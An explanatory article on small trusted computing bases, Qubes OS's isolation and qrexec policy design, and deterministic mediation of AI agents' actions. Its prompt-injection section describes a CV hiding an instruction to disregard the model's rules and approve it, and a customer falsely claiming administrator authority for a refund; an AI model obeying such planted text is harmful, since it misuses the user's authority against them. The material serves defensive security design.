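# The small trusted core of Qubes OS and the mediation of AI agents' actions

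## What is a trusted computing base, and why keep it small?

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, software and configuration whose failure would break the system's security. Anything outside the TCB can crash, misbehave or be taken over by an attacker without breaking that security. Security engineers have tried to make the TCB small since the early 1970s. This aim is central to Qubes OS, a free desktop operating system that splits one computer into isolated virtual machines. It has recently come up again for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on real files and networks. Nobody can yet inspect such a model and establish how it will behave in every case, so one response is to leave the model outside the TCB and put a small piece of ordinary code between it and whatever it might damage.

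In computer security, a component is trusted if it could violate the security goals by misbehaving, and trustworthy if there are good grounds to expect that it won't, according to Wagner's Berkeley lecture notes, *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*. A component can therefore be trusted without being trustworthy. Sheridan (2017), in *Rutkowska*, reported that Joanna Rutkowska, who founded Qubes, told a conference that year that "when I call something 'trusted' I really mean something negative".

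How much belongs in the TCB depends on the definition. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers the protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software. Under Wagner's broader test, if a company relies on a firewall to keep strangers off its network, the TCB includes the firewall and the cabling and routing that force outside traffic through it.

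The TCB also depends on the design, as another of Wagner's examples shows. An archive has to keep government emails so that nobody can destroy a record afterwards. If every official's email program saves a copy in a special folder, the TCB contains all those programs, the operating systems under them and every administrator with full privileges. If a printer in a locked room instead prints the emails on a continuous roll of paper, and a ratchet stops the roll from turning backwards, the TCB contains only the ratchet and the room. It excludes even the printer, although no component has become more reliable.

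### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a security core must do comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write programs to attack it. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

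Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamperproof. The system must invoke it on every access; any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards as the monitor. And the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they can't know that it works in all cases.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed on every count. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including when it handled input and output for a user. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too many to analyse completely, and hired attackers had already broken into it several times. Anderson put little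 weight on such attacks as proof of safety, because a system's security remains unknown even when the attackers fail.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. The two argue that normal use does not reveal security holes, because normal users do not try improper ways to gain access. Finding the holes requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little of it.

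Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing the results of earlier checks. In a typical failure that Wagner describes, a program checks that a path leads to an ordinary file, an attacker then swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement without checking it.

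Least privilege gives each program and user only the powers needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake. If a power is misused, an auditor also has fewer programs to examine, because fewer programs hold that power.

### Hypervisors, agents and confinement

A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine appears to have its own processor, memory and disk, and can run a whole operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder use a simple machine to explain how programs can be kept apart. Its processor holds two numbers that set the range of memory the current program may use, and hardware checks every memory reference against them. Only a supervisor program can change the numbers. A bit in the processor records whether the supervisor is in control, and an ordinary program can switch that bit on only by handing control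 to the supervisor at a fixed entry point. Today's hypervisors rely on much more elaborate hardware, but they also prevent the programs they confine from changing the controls. Qubes uses a hypervisor named Xen.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, and the model writes an action. The program performs the action, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. An action may be a call to a named tool, such as one that sends email, or a shell command, a network request or a script the agent has just written. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring such agents, notes that people routinely give coding agents a software repository, a shell and network access. The agent then works with its user's full authority, sometimes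 for hundreds of steps without review.

This variety matters for complete mediation because a monitor that checks only the declared tools will miss what a running script does. If the agent runs inside a virtual machine, tool calls, commands and scripts all reach the outside world as the same few operations on files and network connections. A "mediator", a layer between this compartment and everything outside it, can check those operations regardless of how the agent produced them.

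Hempel and colleagues separate two properties that such a layer might provide. Confinement guarantees that the agent's effects leave the compartment only through the mediator. Authorisation is the decision about which effects to let through. This follows an older distinction between mechanism, the machinery that can stop an action, and policy, the rules about which actions to stop. In Saltzer and Schroeder's picture of protection as a wall with a door and a guard, the wall and the guard are mechanism, and the guard's list of names is policy.

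Confinement and authorisation call for different kinds of confidence. Confinement can hold even against a hostile agent if the agent's only way out is through the mediator, and the mediator and its host computer work correctly. Engineers can test and inspect these conditions. Authorisation also depends on what the user meant, which users seldom spell out in full. An agent that sends a customer list to the wrong person through an approved mail server has done something the user didn't intend without breaching its confinement.

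### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A well-meaning agent can do such a thing because its language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of any page or file the agent opens as a single stream of text. The model uses that stream to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. Prompt injection is the planting of text that a model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. It is "indirect" when the text comes from material such as a CV or web page rather than from the person giving the model its task.

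Websites used to have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers solved it with queries that keep commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have so complete a fix, because a model makes no inherent distinction between the two. A firmer rule in the prompt does not create that distinction. *Securing AI agents*, by sasylabs, gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service agent whose prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds over $100, and a customer who claims to be the administrator and authorises a $5,000 refund. The model processes the rule and the claim together, so the claim influences whether the model applies the rule.

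Training reduces the problem a good deal. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a method for teaching models which parts of a text may contain instructions. The method raised the share of indirect attacks that a small model resisted from 2.8% to 84.6%. According to 鲍's report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on the company's test of indirect injection. Results across the field are weaker. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as measured by a rule-based check.

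Even with the best of these figures, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. If 97.13% is the chance of resisting any one attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 24 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent under prompt injection is an example of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to put its debugging output in a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

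Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have to pass the compiler a token for the output file, and would have none for the billing file. This works because a programmer can decide which token the compiler uses for each job. Nobody can make the same repair inside a language model. For this reason, David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit an agent's actions with deterministic safeguards that do not use a language model.

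### Size and exposure

Why should those safeguards be small? The basic argument is a short calculation:

expected flaws = lines of code × flaws per line

Wagner gives an industry rate of one to five defects per thousand lines of code. According to Qubes OS's *Security-critical code*, the Qubes TCB has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, compared with tens of millions in Windows, Linux and Mac systems. If Qubes has about 300,000 lines and the others have about 30 million, Qubes would have 300 to 1,500 defects in its TCB and the others would have 30,000 to 150,000. These estimates are crude, because careful teams do better than the average and many defects are useless to an attacker.

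An attacker may need only one exploitable flaw. If such flaws occur independently and the expected number is λ, the chance that there are none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. That chance is practically zero at both λ = 30,000 and λ = 300, and it reaches 5% at λ = 3 and 61% at λ = 0.5. A hundredfold cut in size can therefore make flaws rarer and audits much cheaper while leaving it almost certain that a flaw remains. Doing better requires a core small enough for people to check in full, as Anderson required. The Qubes TCB is not obviously that small. It is about as large as the operating system that Anderson rejected, or larger, since one line of C usually becomes several machine instructions.

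Size is only part of the calculation, however, because a flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it:

reachable flaws = lines of code × flaws per line × share of the code within reach

*Trusted parts*, an early Qubes document, applies this argument to dom0, the system's administrative domain, saying that it has no network connection and so "is not exposed". The same document lists Xen and parts of the networking code as exposed to compromised machines. Size and exposure are separate, and a designer can reduce either one. At Wagner's rate, a core of 300,000 lines, of which an attacker can reach 2%, has 6 to 30 reachable defects. A 20,000-line program that handles hostile input throughout has more, 20 to 100.

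For AI agents, the two aims conflict. A mediator that checks everything an agent does must read everything the agent sends, so complete mediation exposes it to all of that input, however short its code is. The question is whether a small, non-learned layer, made of ordinary code and explicit rules with no trained model, should check every action of an AI agent despite this exposure. Such a layer could enforce the $100 refund limit in a few lines, but it is much less clear what code it would need to recognise a refund that the customer does not deserve.

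## What does Qubes keep out of its privileged domain?

Qubes keeps the user's applications, the network drivers and most handling of USB devices out of dom0, its privileged domain. These run in separate virtual machines called qubes. Dom0 keeps the desktop, the disks and the settings of every qube. It has no network connection, so an attacker on the internet has to take over a less powerful qube first.

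Before the system's first release, Rutkowska and Wojtczuk (2010) gave the reasons for this layout in *Qubes OS Architecture*. They did not expect anyone to fix every bug in ordinary software or detect every malicious program. On Windows, Mac and Linux systems, the Wi-Fi driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so one flaw in the driver can expose all the user's programs and data. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk wanted the user to lose only the network connection, at worst, from the same flaw. The project has since changed parts of their plan, and Qubes OS's *Architecture* now recommends their document for historical interest only.

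### The parts of the system

The Xen hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, with nothing beneath it to contain a fault, so a single bug in Xen can compromise the whole system. Dom0, the first virtual machine that Xen starts, has almost as much power. It can't change Xen's memory, but it can read and change the memory of every qube. In release 4.3, announced in December 2025, dom0 runs Fedora 41, a version of Linux (Qubes OS, 2025).

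App qubes hold the user's applications and files. Users decide how to divide their work among them, and Rutkowska and Wojtczuk suggested dividing it by what an attacker would gain. A user can visit every online shop where they pay with the same credit card from one qube, because a single malicious shop could steal the number anyway and a second theft would add little. A qube can also run without network access. In *Qubes Networking Intro* (2011), Rutkowska describes keeping her main encryption keys in an offline qube called "vault".

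An app qube gets its operating system and programs from a template that many qubes share and none of them can change. One update to the template updates every qube that uses it. If a program in an app qube writes to a system file, the change goes into a temporary layer that Qubes discards at shutdown, while the user's own files stay in private storage. A restart therefore clears malware out of the system files but not the home directory, where it can hide in a browser plugin or a start-up script. A disposable qube discards the home directory as well, so it is suitable for opening a suspicious attachment.

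Three other qubes provide services. The network qube, sys-net, controls the network hardware. The firewall qube, sys-firewall, sits between sys-net and the app qubes and blocks traffic from one app qube to another. The USB qube, sys-usb, controls the USB ports. LWN, a Linux news site, describes sys-net and sys-usb as untrusted, the firewall qube as moderately trusted and the administrative qube, dom0, as ultimately trusted.

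The USB qube handles the complicated USB protocols and can present a memory stick to an app qube as a plain disk. The app qube must still interpret the disk's partition table and files, so a malicious stick can attack the code that does this. Rutkowska (2014), in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, saw little sense in giving the keyboard and mouse to a USB qube, because an attacker who controls them can issue commands as the user. Most laptops avoided the problem at the time because their built-in keyboards did not use USB.

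### How an unprivileged qube can own a network card

A network card uses direct memory access to read and write packets in memory without passing them through the processor. Its driver gives it the addresses to use. On a computer with no further protection, a hostile driver in sys-net could give the card an address in dom0's memory. The card would then read dom0's secrets or overwrite its programs, although sys-net itself has no access to that memory.

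The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. This hardware checks every memory access by a device, much as the processor checks every memory access by a program. Xen configures the IOMMU so that the network card can access only sys-net's memory. Sys-net can program the card in any way, but it can't change the IOMMU's settings.

Qubes relies completely on this hardware, which has failed before. Rutkowska recalls presenting an attack in 2011 on VT-d, Intel's version of the IOMMU. The attack worked because Intel had sold systems without the part of the protection that controls the interrupt signals devices send to the processor.

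### Why the firewall has its own qube

Sys-firewall limits which connections an app qube may open. A user might allow a work qube to contact only the company's mail server, so that accidentally clicking a link in an email doesn't open a hostile website in that qube. According to Qubes OS's *Firewall*, dom0 stores the rules and sys-firewall enforces them.

In 2010 Rutkowska and Wojtczuk planned to put this filter inside each app qube. They ruled out the network qube, since an attacker who controlled it could tamper with the rules. By the following April the filter had a qube of its own, and Rutkowska (2011), in *RFC*, explained the choice with an attack in four steps:

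1. An attacker takes over the network qube, for example through a bug in the program that obtains a network address.
2. The attacker changes the firewall rules kept there, so that the work qube may contact any site.
3. The attacker emails the user a link to a site that exploits a flaw in the browser.
4. The user clicks on the link, and the attacker takes over the work qube.

A separate firewall qube blocks step 2, but the attacker may not need that step. The firewall's rules use numerical internet addresses, and sys-net carries the packets. When the browser looks up the hostile site, an attacker in sys-net can reply with the address of the permitted mail server. The firewall then lets the browser's request through, and the attacker intercepts it and sends back a malicious page. Rutkowska described this trick for an attacker on the same airport Wi-Fi, and an attacker who controls sys-net is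 in the same position. In her view, only restricting traffic to IPsec, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates network traffic, would reliably prevent it.

Rutkowska also warned users not to treat the firewall as a barrier against leaks. A compromised work qube with access to a mail server can email stolen files to the attacker. Two compromised qubes can also signal to each other without using the network, through side effects such as processor cache timing.

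### A worked example: a flaw in the Wi-Fi driver

Suppose an attacker in an airport sends malformed wireless packets to a laptop running Qubes and takes over sys-net through a flaw in the Wi-Fi driver. The attacker controls the network card and all the traffic that passes through it, and can read or alter unencrypted data, send the user's programs to false addresses, or cut the connection. They can also obtain the Wi-Fi password, because the user enters it in a program running in sys-net. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk point out that, apart from obtaining the password, the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi can already do much the same. They expect applications to protect themselves with encryption.

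An attacker who controls sys-net can't read the files or memory of any other qube, the keyboard input, or the screen. The attacker also can't decrypt encrypted traffic, because the keys are in the app qubes, or access the firewall rules, which are in dom0 and sys-firewall. An offline vault receives no packets from sys-net, nor does a qube that connects through a second network qube with its own network card.

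To go further, the attacker needs at least one more flaw or weakness. There are several possibilities:

- A flaw in Xen, or in a dom0 program that answers requests from qubes, could give the attacker the whole machine.
- A way round the IOMMU would let the network card read and write memory outside sys-net, with the same result.
- A flaw in the network code of sys-firewall would give the attacker that qube and the power to ignore its rules. From there they could attack the network code of an app qube and reach its files.
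- Malicious firmware on the network card could wait for a restart and alter the boot software before the IOMMU's protection begins. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk planned to defeat this with an Intel technology that checks the boot software. Secure booting is optional in Qubes.

Sys-firewall and the app qubes are harder to attack than sys-net because they have less network code. They need a simple virtual network driver and code for the basic internet protocols (TCP/IP), but no Wi-Fi driver or program for obtaining a network address.

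Rutkowska and Wojtczuk think an attack is much less likely if it needs two flaws instead of one. That depends on the flaws being independent. Suppose the attacker has a 20% chance of knowing a usable flaw in the Wi-Fi driver, and a 5% chance of knowing one in the TCP/IP code of any given qube. To reach an app qube, the attacker must break the driver in sys-net, then the TCP/IP code in sys-firewall, and then that in the app qube. If these chances are independent, the chance of reaching the app qube is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.05%.

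But all three qubes normally run Linux, so the same TCP/IP flaw may work in both sys-firewall and the app qube. The chance is then 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, which is twenty times higher. If the flaw also works against sys-net from outside, the attacker no longer needs to attack the driver and the chance is 5%. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk saw this problem and suggested running a different operating system, such as FreeBSD, in the network qube.

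### How dom0 shows windows and receives updates

Dom0 shows the windows of all the qubes on one screen without letting any qube see the others' windows. Each app qube has its own display server, which draws into ordinary memory as if a screen were attached. Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* explains that a program called qubes-gui runs in each app qube and reports new and changed windows to qubes-guid, which normally runs in dom0 and displays their contents on the real screen. Keystrokes and mouse movements go the other way, to the window the user has selected.

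Dom0 draws a coloured frame around each window and puts the qube's name in the title bar. The user chooses the colours, for example red for a qube used for random browsing and blue for work. A hostile program in the red qube can display an exact copy of the company's login page, and even draw a blue frame around it, but dom0 will still draw a red frame around the whole window. According to the Qubes OS project, applications cannot fake these frames. The defence depends on the user noticing the colour.

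Messages from app qubes reach qubes-guid in dom0, so a flaw in how it handles them could compromise the whole system. In *Untrusting your GUI subsystem* (2010), Rutkowska explains that the team wrote a very simple protocol for these messages instead of using an established one with more features. As a result, applications could not use the graphics card to speed up 3D images.

Dom0 also has to install software updates that it can't download. A qube with network access fetches the packages and hands them to a receiving program in dom0. Dom0 then uses RPM, Fedora's package software, to check their digital signatures. The qube that downloads an update could withhold it, but couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature. This protection fails if the checking code has a flaw or somebody steals the signing key.

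### The code that Qubes calls security-critical

The Qubes OS project publishes a list of code whose compromise could break the system's security. The project wrote eight of the listed components and took the others from elsewhere.

| Component | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| libvchan, dom0 side | Carries messages between dom0 and the qubes | Qubes |
| qubes-guid | Displays the windows of app qubes | Qubes |
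| pacat-simple-vchan | Handles sound for the qubes | Qubes |
| qrexec_daemon | Handles requests for services in other qubes | Qubes |
| qmemman | Divides memory among the qubes | Qubes |
| qubes.ReceiveUpdates | Receives updates for dom0 | Qubes |
| qubes.SyncAppMenus | Puts a qube's programs in the desktop menu | Qubes |
| qubes.Filecopy | Receives files from another qube; runs in the receiving qube | Qubes |
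| Xen | Keeps the virtual machines apart | Third party |
| Xenstore | Holds system settings that the qubes can consult | Third party |
| Xen's block backend | Provides virtual disks from within dom0's kernel | Third party |
| RPM | Checks the signatures on dom0 updates | Third party |
| Log viewers in dom0 | Display logs that qubes can influence; only "somewhat trusted" | Third party |

The project says it can't review the third-party components thoroughly, so it "more or less 'blindly'" trusts them. This is a serious gap, because people usually keep a TCB small so that they can check all of it. Xen is the most critical component and one of the larger ones. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk expected it to have between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of code, depending on how much the project could remove. The Qubes developers depend on other people to audit Xen, so its record of flaws is an important test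 of the design.

### Is dom0 really minimal?

The project says it aims to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) "to an absolute minimum". It estimates the TCB at hundreds of thousands of lines of C. This is roughly a hundredth of the figure for a mainstream system, or two orders of magnitude less, though the project calls the difference "several orders of magnitude".

The figure can't include everything in dom0. Dom0 runs a Linux kernel, device drivers and a full desktop, and the project estimates that an ordinary Linux system has tens of millions of lines of trusted code. Most of dom0 belongs in the TCB by the usual definition, since a backdoor in the desktop software, for instance, could control every application on the screen. The smaller figure makes sense as an estimate of Xen and the code that qubes can reach.

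In Qubes's early days, supporters of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, similarly objected that Xen plus a Linux dom0 had about as much trusted code as Linux plus KVM. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk replied that Xen allows most drivers to move out of dom0. Attackers would then have only two programs to target there, the one that displays windows and the one that stores shared settings. The rest of dom0's Linux would still be powerful but hard to reach.

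This argument works well for accidental flaws, because an attacker in sys-net can't exploit a bug in dom0's file manager without some way of sending it data. Rutkowska made the same point about drivers in 2014, when she wrote that creating a network qube "hardly solves any problem automatically". The benefit comes from replacing a large interface, such as a Wi-Fi driver exposed to radio signals, with a much smaller one between virtual machines.

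The argument is weaker for malicious software, which can arrive in dom0 as a validly signed update. The amount of code then matters even if no qube can reach it, because each package adds people whose honesty and security the user relies on. The Qubes project says that in practice it trusts software from the Fedora Project, which also supplies dom0's operating system.

The interface has also grown. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk counted two exposed programs in dom0, and the current list has eleven components there. The two researchers had planned to move the disk drivers into a storage qube that would handle only encrypted or signed data, so that an attacker who controlled it could neither read private files nor usefully alter system files. The block backend is still in dom0's kernel. The list also includes log viewers, which are ordinary programs for reading text, because an attacker can put text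 in the logs that the viewer must process when someone opens them in dom0.

### Moving the desktop out of dom0

Rutkowska and Wojtczuk considered moving the desktop into a separate qube in 2010 and decided against it. An attacker who controls the desktop can see and operate every application, and so effectively controls the system. A separate qube could still stop that attacker from permanently changing the system files. They judged this benefit too small to justify a more complicated design.

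Later that year, Rutkowska explained why the desktop is harder to isolate than the network or the disks. Applications can encrypt what they send through sys-net, and a qube can encrypt what it writes to disk, but the desktop needs readable images to display. She proposed keeping the keyboard and mouse in dom0 and moving the display into a qube with no way to send data out. An attacker there could still deceive the user, for example by swapping the "OK" and "Cancel" labels or changing a payment amount on the screen. Rutkowska did not know how to solve this with the hardware of the time.

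The project later returned to the idea. Qubes OS's *GUI domain* (2020) describes a separate qube for the display and some system management. In *Next major release of Qubes OS*, lead developer Marczykowski-Górecki plans for users to work in this qube and no longer interact directly with "all-powerful dom0". The move required a new way of sharing windows, because the older method used a function that can read all the memory of any qube, which is safe only in dom0. Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* describes the new method, in which each app qube grants access only to the memory that holds its windows.

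Qubes OS release 4.1 offered a desktop outside dom0 as an experiment, according to its release notes. The notes for release 4.3 report better support but still list it as experimental. Qubes OS (2026) announced in June that the next patch release, 4.3.1, was mainly security updates and bug fixes. The desktop therefore remains in dom0 unless an advanced user moves it.

Moving the desktop out of dom0 doesn't necessarily take away much of its power. The setup in Qubes OS's *GUI domain* instructions gives the desktop's new qube no network connection, but by default gives it administrative permissions over the whole system. An attacker who took over the desktop could therefore still reconfigure the other qubes. A user can reduce these permissions to read-only access.

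## How does Qubes decide what one qube may ask of another?

Qubes checks each request against a list of rules in dom0, which determine whether dom0 allows it, denies it or asks the user. A program in one qube uses a mechanism called qrexec to request a named service in another, such as `qubes.Filecopy`, which receives files. Complete isolation would make the system hard to use, because people need to copy files between qubes, open links and synchronise clocks.

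### A call, step by step

Each running qube contains a qrexec helper program, which is connected to a partner program in dom0 that serves only that qube. The account of these internals in Qubes OS's *Qrexec* documentation gives the following sequence for a call from a qube named `untrusted` to one named `work`:

1. A program in `untrusted` tells the helper which service it wants and in which qube.
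2. The helper passes the request to its partner in dom0.
3. Dom0 looks up the policy, and shows the user a prompt if the matching rule requires one.
4. If the answer is no, dom0 returns a refusal. If it is yes, dom0 tells `work` to start the service and gives both qubes the details of a direct connection.
5. The dom0 program that arranged the connection exits, and data passes directly between the two qubes.

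Each partner program serves only one qube, so a hostile qube can't make a request in another's name. Dom0 also passes the caller's name to the receiving service, which can rely on it. The system can therefore identify callers reliably, as complete mediation requires.

Dom0 checks the policy once per call, when the connection opens, not for each message. Before release 4.1, a call still took about 300 milliseconds to set up, so the program for managing qubes, which makes many calls, needed 37 seconds to start in a separate desktop qube. According to Qubes OS's *New qrexec policy system* (2020), release 4.1 reduced the startup time to less than five seconds, mainly by keeping the policy in memory.

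### The rules

A rule has five columns: the service, an optional argument, the source, the destination and the action. The argument narrows the request, for instance to one USB device. An asterisk matches anything, so `* * work personal deny` blocks every service the work qube requests from the personal qube. A rule can also apply to all qubes with a certain tag.

Qrexec reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. The rules can be spread over several files, which it reads in order of their names, so a user's own rules in `30-user.policy` take precedence over the defaults in `90-default.policy`. If no rule matches, as when the policy is empty, qrexec refuses the call. A syntax error anywhere prevents the whole policy from loading, so that the mistake can't grant a permission.

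However, a call can reach a qube even if a rule explicitly forbids it. An earlier rule can allow the call and redirect it to that qube, and according to the guide to the rules in Qubes OS's *Qrexec* documentation, qrexec does not check the new destination against the policy. Anyone auditing the policy therefore has to read the rules in order, including their redirections.

The *Default qrexec policy* file treats common requests from ordinary qubes as follows:

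| Request | Default action |
|---|---|
| Copy a file to another qube | Ask |
| Open a file or link in a new disposable qube | Allow |
| Open a file or link in another existing qube | Ask |
| Get the date and time from dom0 | Allow, except for qubes tagged as anonymous |
| Connect to a network port in another qube | Deny |
| Run any command in a new disposable qube | Allow |
| Run any command in another existing qube | Deny |

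A caller that could run any command in an existing qube would have full control of that qube. According to comments in the file, asking the user for approval would not make this safe, because a compromised qube could substitute a different command after the user approved the call.

### Copying a file from an untrusted qube to a work qube

Suppose the user has downloaded a report in `untrusted` and wants to read it in `work`. The default policy contains this rule, in which `@anyvm` means any qube except dom0:

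```
qubes.Filecopy  *  @anyvm  @anyvm  ask
```

The user right-clicks the file and chooses to copy it to another qube. Dom0 then shows a prompt listing the destinations that the policy permits. By default it preselects none of them, even if the calling program named one, so a compromised qube can't fill in a destination that the user might accept just by pressing Enter. The user selects `work`, and the file arrives there in the folder `QubesIncoming/untrusted`.

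The user has approved a file copy between two particular qubes, but not the contents of the file, which are sent over a connection that opens only after the approval. Malware in `untrusted` could therefore wait until the user starts a copy, and then send a different file in its place.

To prevent copies from `untrusted` to `work` altogether, the user can put a deny rule first:

```
qubes.Filecopy  *  untrusted  work    deny
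qubes.Filecopy  *  @anyvm     @anyvm  ask
```

If a program in `untrusted` now requests a copy to `work` by name, the first rule matches. Qrexec refuses the call and, by default, notifies the user. If the program names no destination, only the second rule matches, and the prompt appears without `work` in its list of destinations. If the two rules were in the opposite order, the ask rule would match every copy and the deny rule would have no effect.

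The deny rule blocks only direct copies from `untrusted` to `work`. The user could still approve a copy from `untrusted` to `personal` and later one from `personal` to `work`, because qrexec checks each call separately and does not track where a file came from. An example in Qubes OS's *RPC policies* prevents this by tagging all work qubes. Tagged qubes may copy files to one another, but not to or from other qubes.

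An ask rule is more flexible than a deny rule, but it depends on the user's judgement. The Qubes OS project recommends precise allow and deny rules where possible, because each decision is a chance to make a mistake and people tire of approving prompts.

### Why the receiving service must be secure

Dom0 authorises a connection without examining the data that passes through it. If dom0 scanned a file for malware, the most powerful part of the system would be processing possibly hostile data. Qubes avoids this risk, but the receiving qube must handle the file safely on its own.

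In early versions of Qubes, dom0 copied files by attaching a virtual disk first to one qube and then to the other. The receiving qube's kernel had to interpret a partition table and file system that the sender controlled. Qubes OS's *Inter-qube file copying (qfilecopy)* describes the present method, in which a small program reads a simple stream of files, directories and links. About 100 lines of its code interpret the incoming data, and the developers avoided the standard archive programs, tar and cpio, to avoid inheriting their flaws. The program can write only to the folder set aside for that sender's files, so the sender can't use it to overwrite other files.

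The project counts this receiver as trusted code, although it runs in an ordinary qube, because a flaw in it could let one qube take over another when the user approves a copy. At Wagner's industry rate, 100 lines would contain 0.1 to 0.5 defects on average. If defects occur independently, the chance of having none is 61% to 90%. Few parts of the Qubes TCB are small enough to be this likely to have no defects.

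A file can be dangerous even if the receiver is secure. Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files* gives the example of a JPEG that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The guide advises users to copy data only from more trusted to less trusted qubes, which would rule out moving the report into `work`. The user could instead open the report in a disposable qube, which the default policy allows.

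Release 4.2.0 restricted copying between qubes by rejecting file names with non-Latin characters and certain symbols, because some software handles unusual names unsafely. Users responded by packing their files into archives before copying them. Qubes OS (2024) judged this far more dangerous than the names themselves and relaxed the check in release 4.2.2. Users can restore the strict check with one deny rule.

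Service arguments give dom0 some control over the content of a request. The older service for running commands, `qubes.VMShell`, receives the command over the connection, after dom0 has made its decision. A newer one, `qubes.VMExec`, takes the command as its argument, so dom0 can log it, show it in the prompt or allow only certain commands. To make room for this, release 4.1 raised the maximum length of the service name and argument from 63 characters to 65,000.

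The caller still controls the input to the approved command. If a rule allowed `python` with no arguments, the caller could send any Python program over the connection and run it. Longer arguments also expose dom0 to more text from hostile qubes. Even the choice of symbols can matter in such code. The developers replaced `$` in policy keywords with `@` because shells give `$` a special meaning, which could in theory have caused a security problem.

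### Managing other qubes without being dom0

The Admin API is a set of qrexec services through which a chosen qube can manage others. It includes calls to create, start and delete qubes, change their settings, and attach devices. A program in dom0 carries out the calls, subject to the same kind of policy as a file copy. Qubes OS's *Qubes Admin API* (2017) gives the example of a company's IT department that needs to manage employees' computers remotely. Running its management software in dom0 would require connecting dom0 to a network, and a bug in the software could expose the whole system.

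In the current format, the rules for a qube named `manager` might be:

```
admin.vm.Create.AppVM  *       manager  dom0                     allow
admin.vm.property.Set  +netvm  manager  @tag:created-by-manager  allow target=dom0
```

The first rule allows `manager` to create app qubes. Qubes automatically tags each new one with the name of its creator, and no Admin API call can change that tag. The second rule allows `manager` to choose the network qube for the qubes it has created, but not for the user's other qubes.

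The second rule controls which setting `manager` may change, but not the new value. `manager` could therefore connect one of its offline qubes to any network qube on the computer. Qubes OS's *Admin API* lists this as an unsolved problem in the policy language, although a developer can write an extension that restricts the values.

Other permissions are more dangerous. No Admin API call directly runs code in a managed qube, but a manager with the right permissions can supply a template containing malicious software. A related set of calls can replace the qrexec policy, and dom0 checks only that the new policy is valid, not that it is sensible. A qube with access to these calls could grant itself any other permission, so it is effectively as powerful as dom0.

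The developers argue that the Admin API reduces the amount of trusted code. Installing a template from an outside supplier used to mean running the supplier's installation scripts in dom0. With the Admin API, an unprivileged qube can unpack the template and run the scripts, and dom0 copies the resulting disk image without interpreting it. A malicious template can then compromise only the qubes based on it. This improves security, but dom0 now has to handle dozens of new kinds of request. The benefit depends on granting each management qube only the few calls it needs. The same applies to a community project that gives AI agents access to the API.

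### Checking crossings or checking every step

Qrexec controls requests between qubes, and sys-firewall controls ordinary network traffic under its own rules. Neither checks what happens inside a qube. According to the Qubes *Security design goals*, Qubes does not try to isolate programs in the same qube from one another, and an attacker can compromise a faulty browser in a qube as easily as on ordinary Linux.

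Inside a standard qube, any program can even become root, the Linux administrator account, without a password. Rutkowska defends this choice in a comment reproduced in Qubes OS's *Passwordless root access in qubes*. An attacker who controls the user's account can already read all the user's files in that qube, and a restart discards changes to the system files. Root access might help an attacker exploit a flaw in Xen, but Rutkowska argues that anyone able to do that could almost certainly become root anyway. The developers still hold this view, though they leave passwordless root out of the minimal templates for advanced users, and other users can remove it.

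For an AI agent, "mediate all actions" can therefore mean checking every crossing of the boundary around the agent's compartment, or checking every step the agent takes inside it. Qubes supports only the first. Suppose a coding agent in `work` takes 200 steps. It reads files, edits them, runs tests, deletes a folder by mistake and finally asks to copy one file to another qube. Qrexec checks only the copy. If the agent uploads the file to a website instead, it makes no qrexec call, and only the firewall rules apply.

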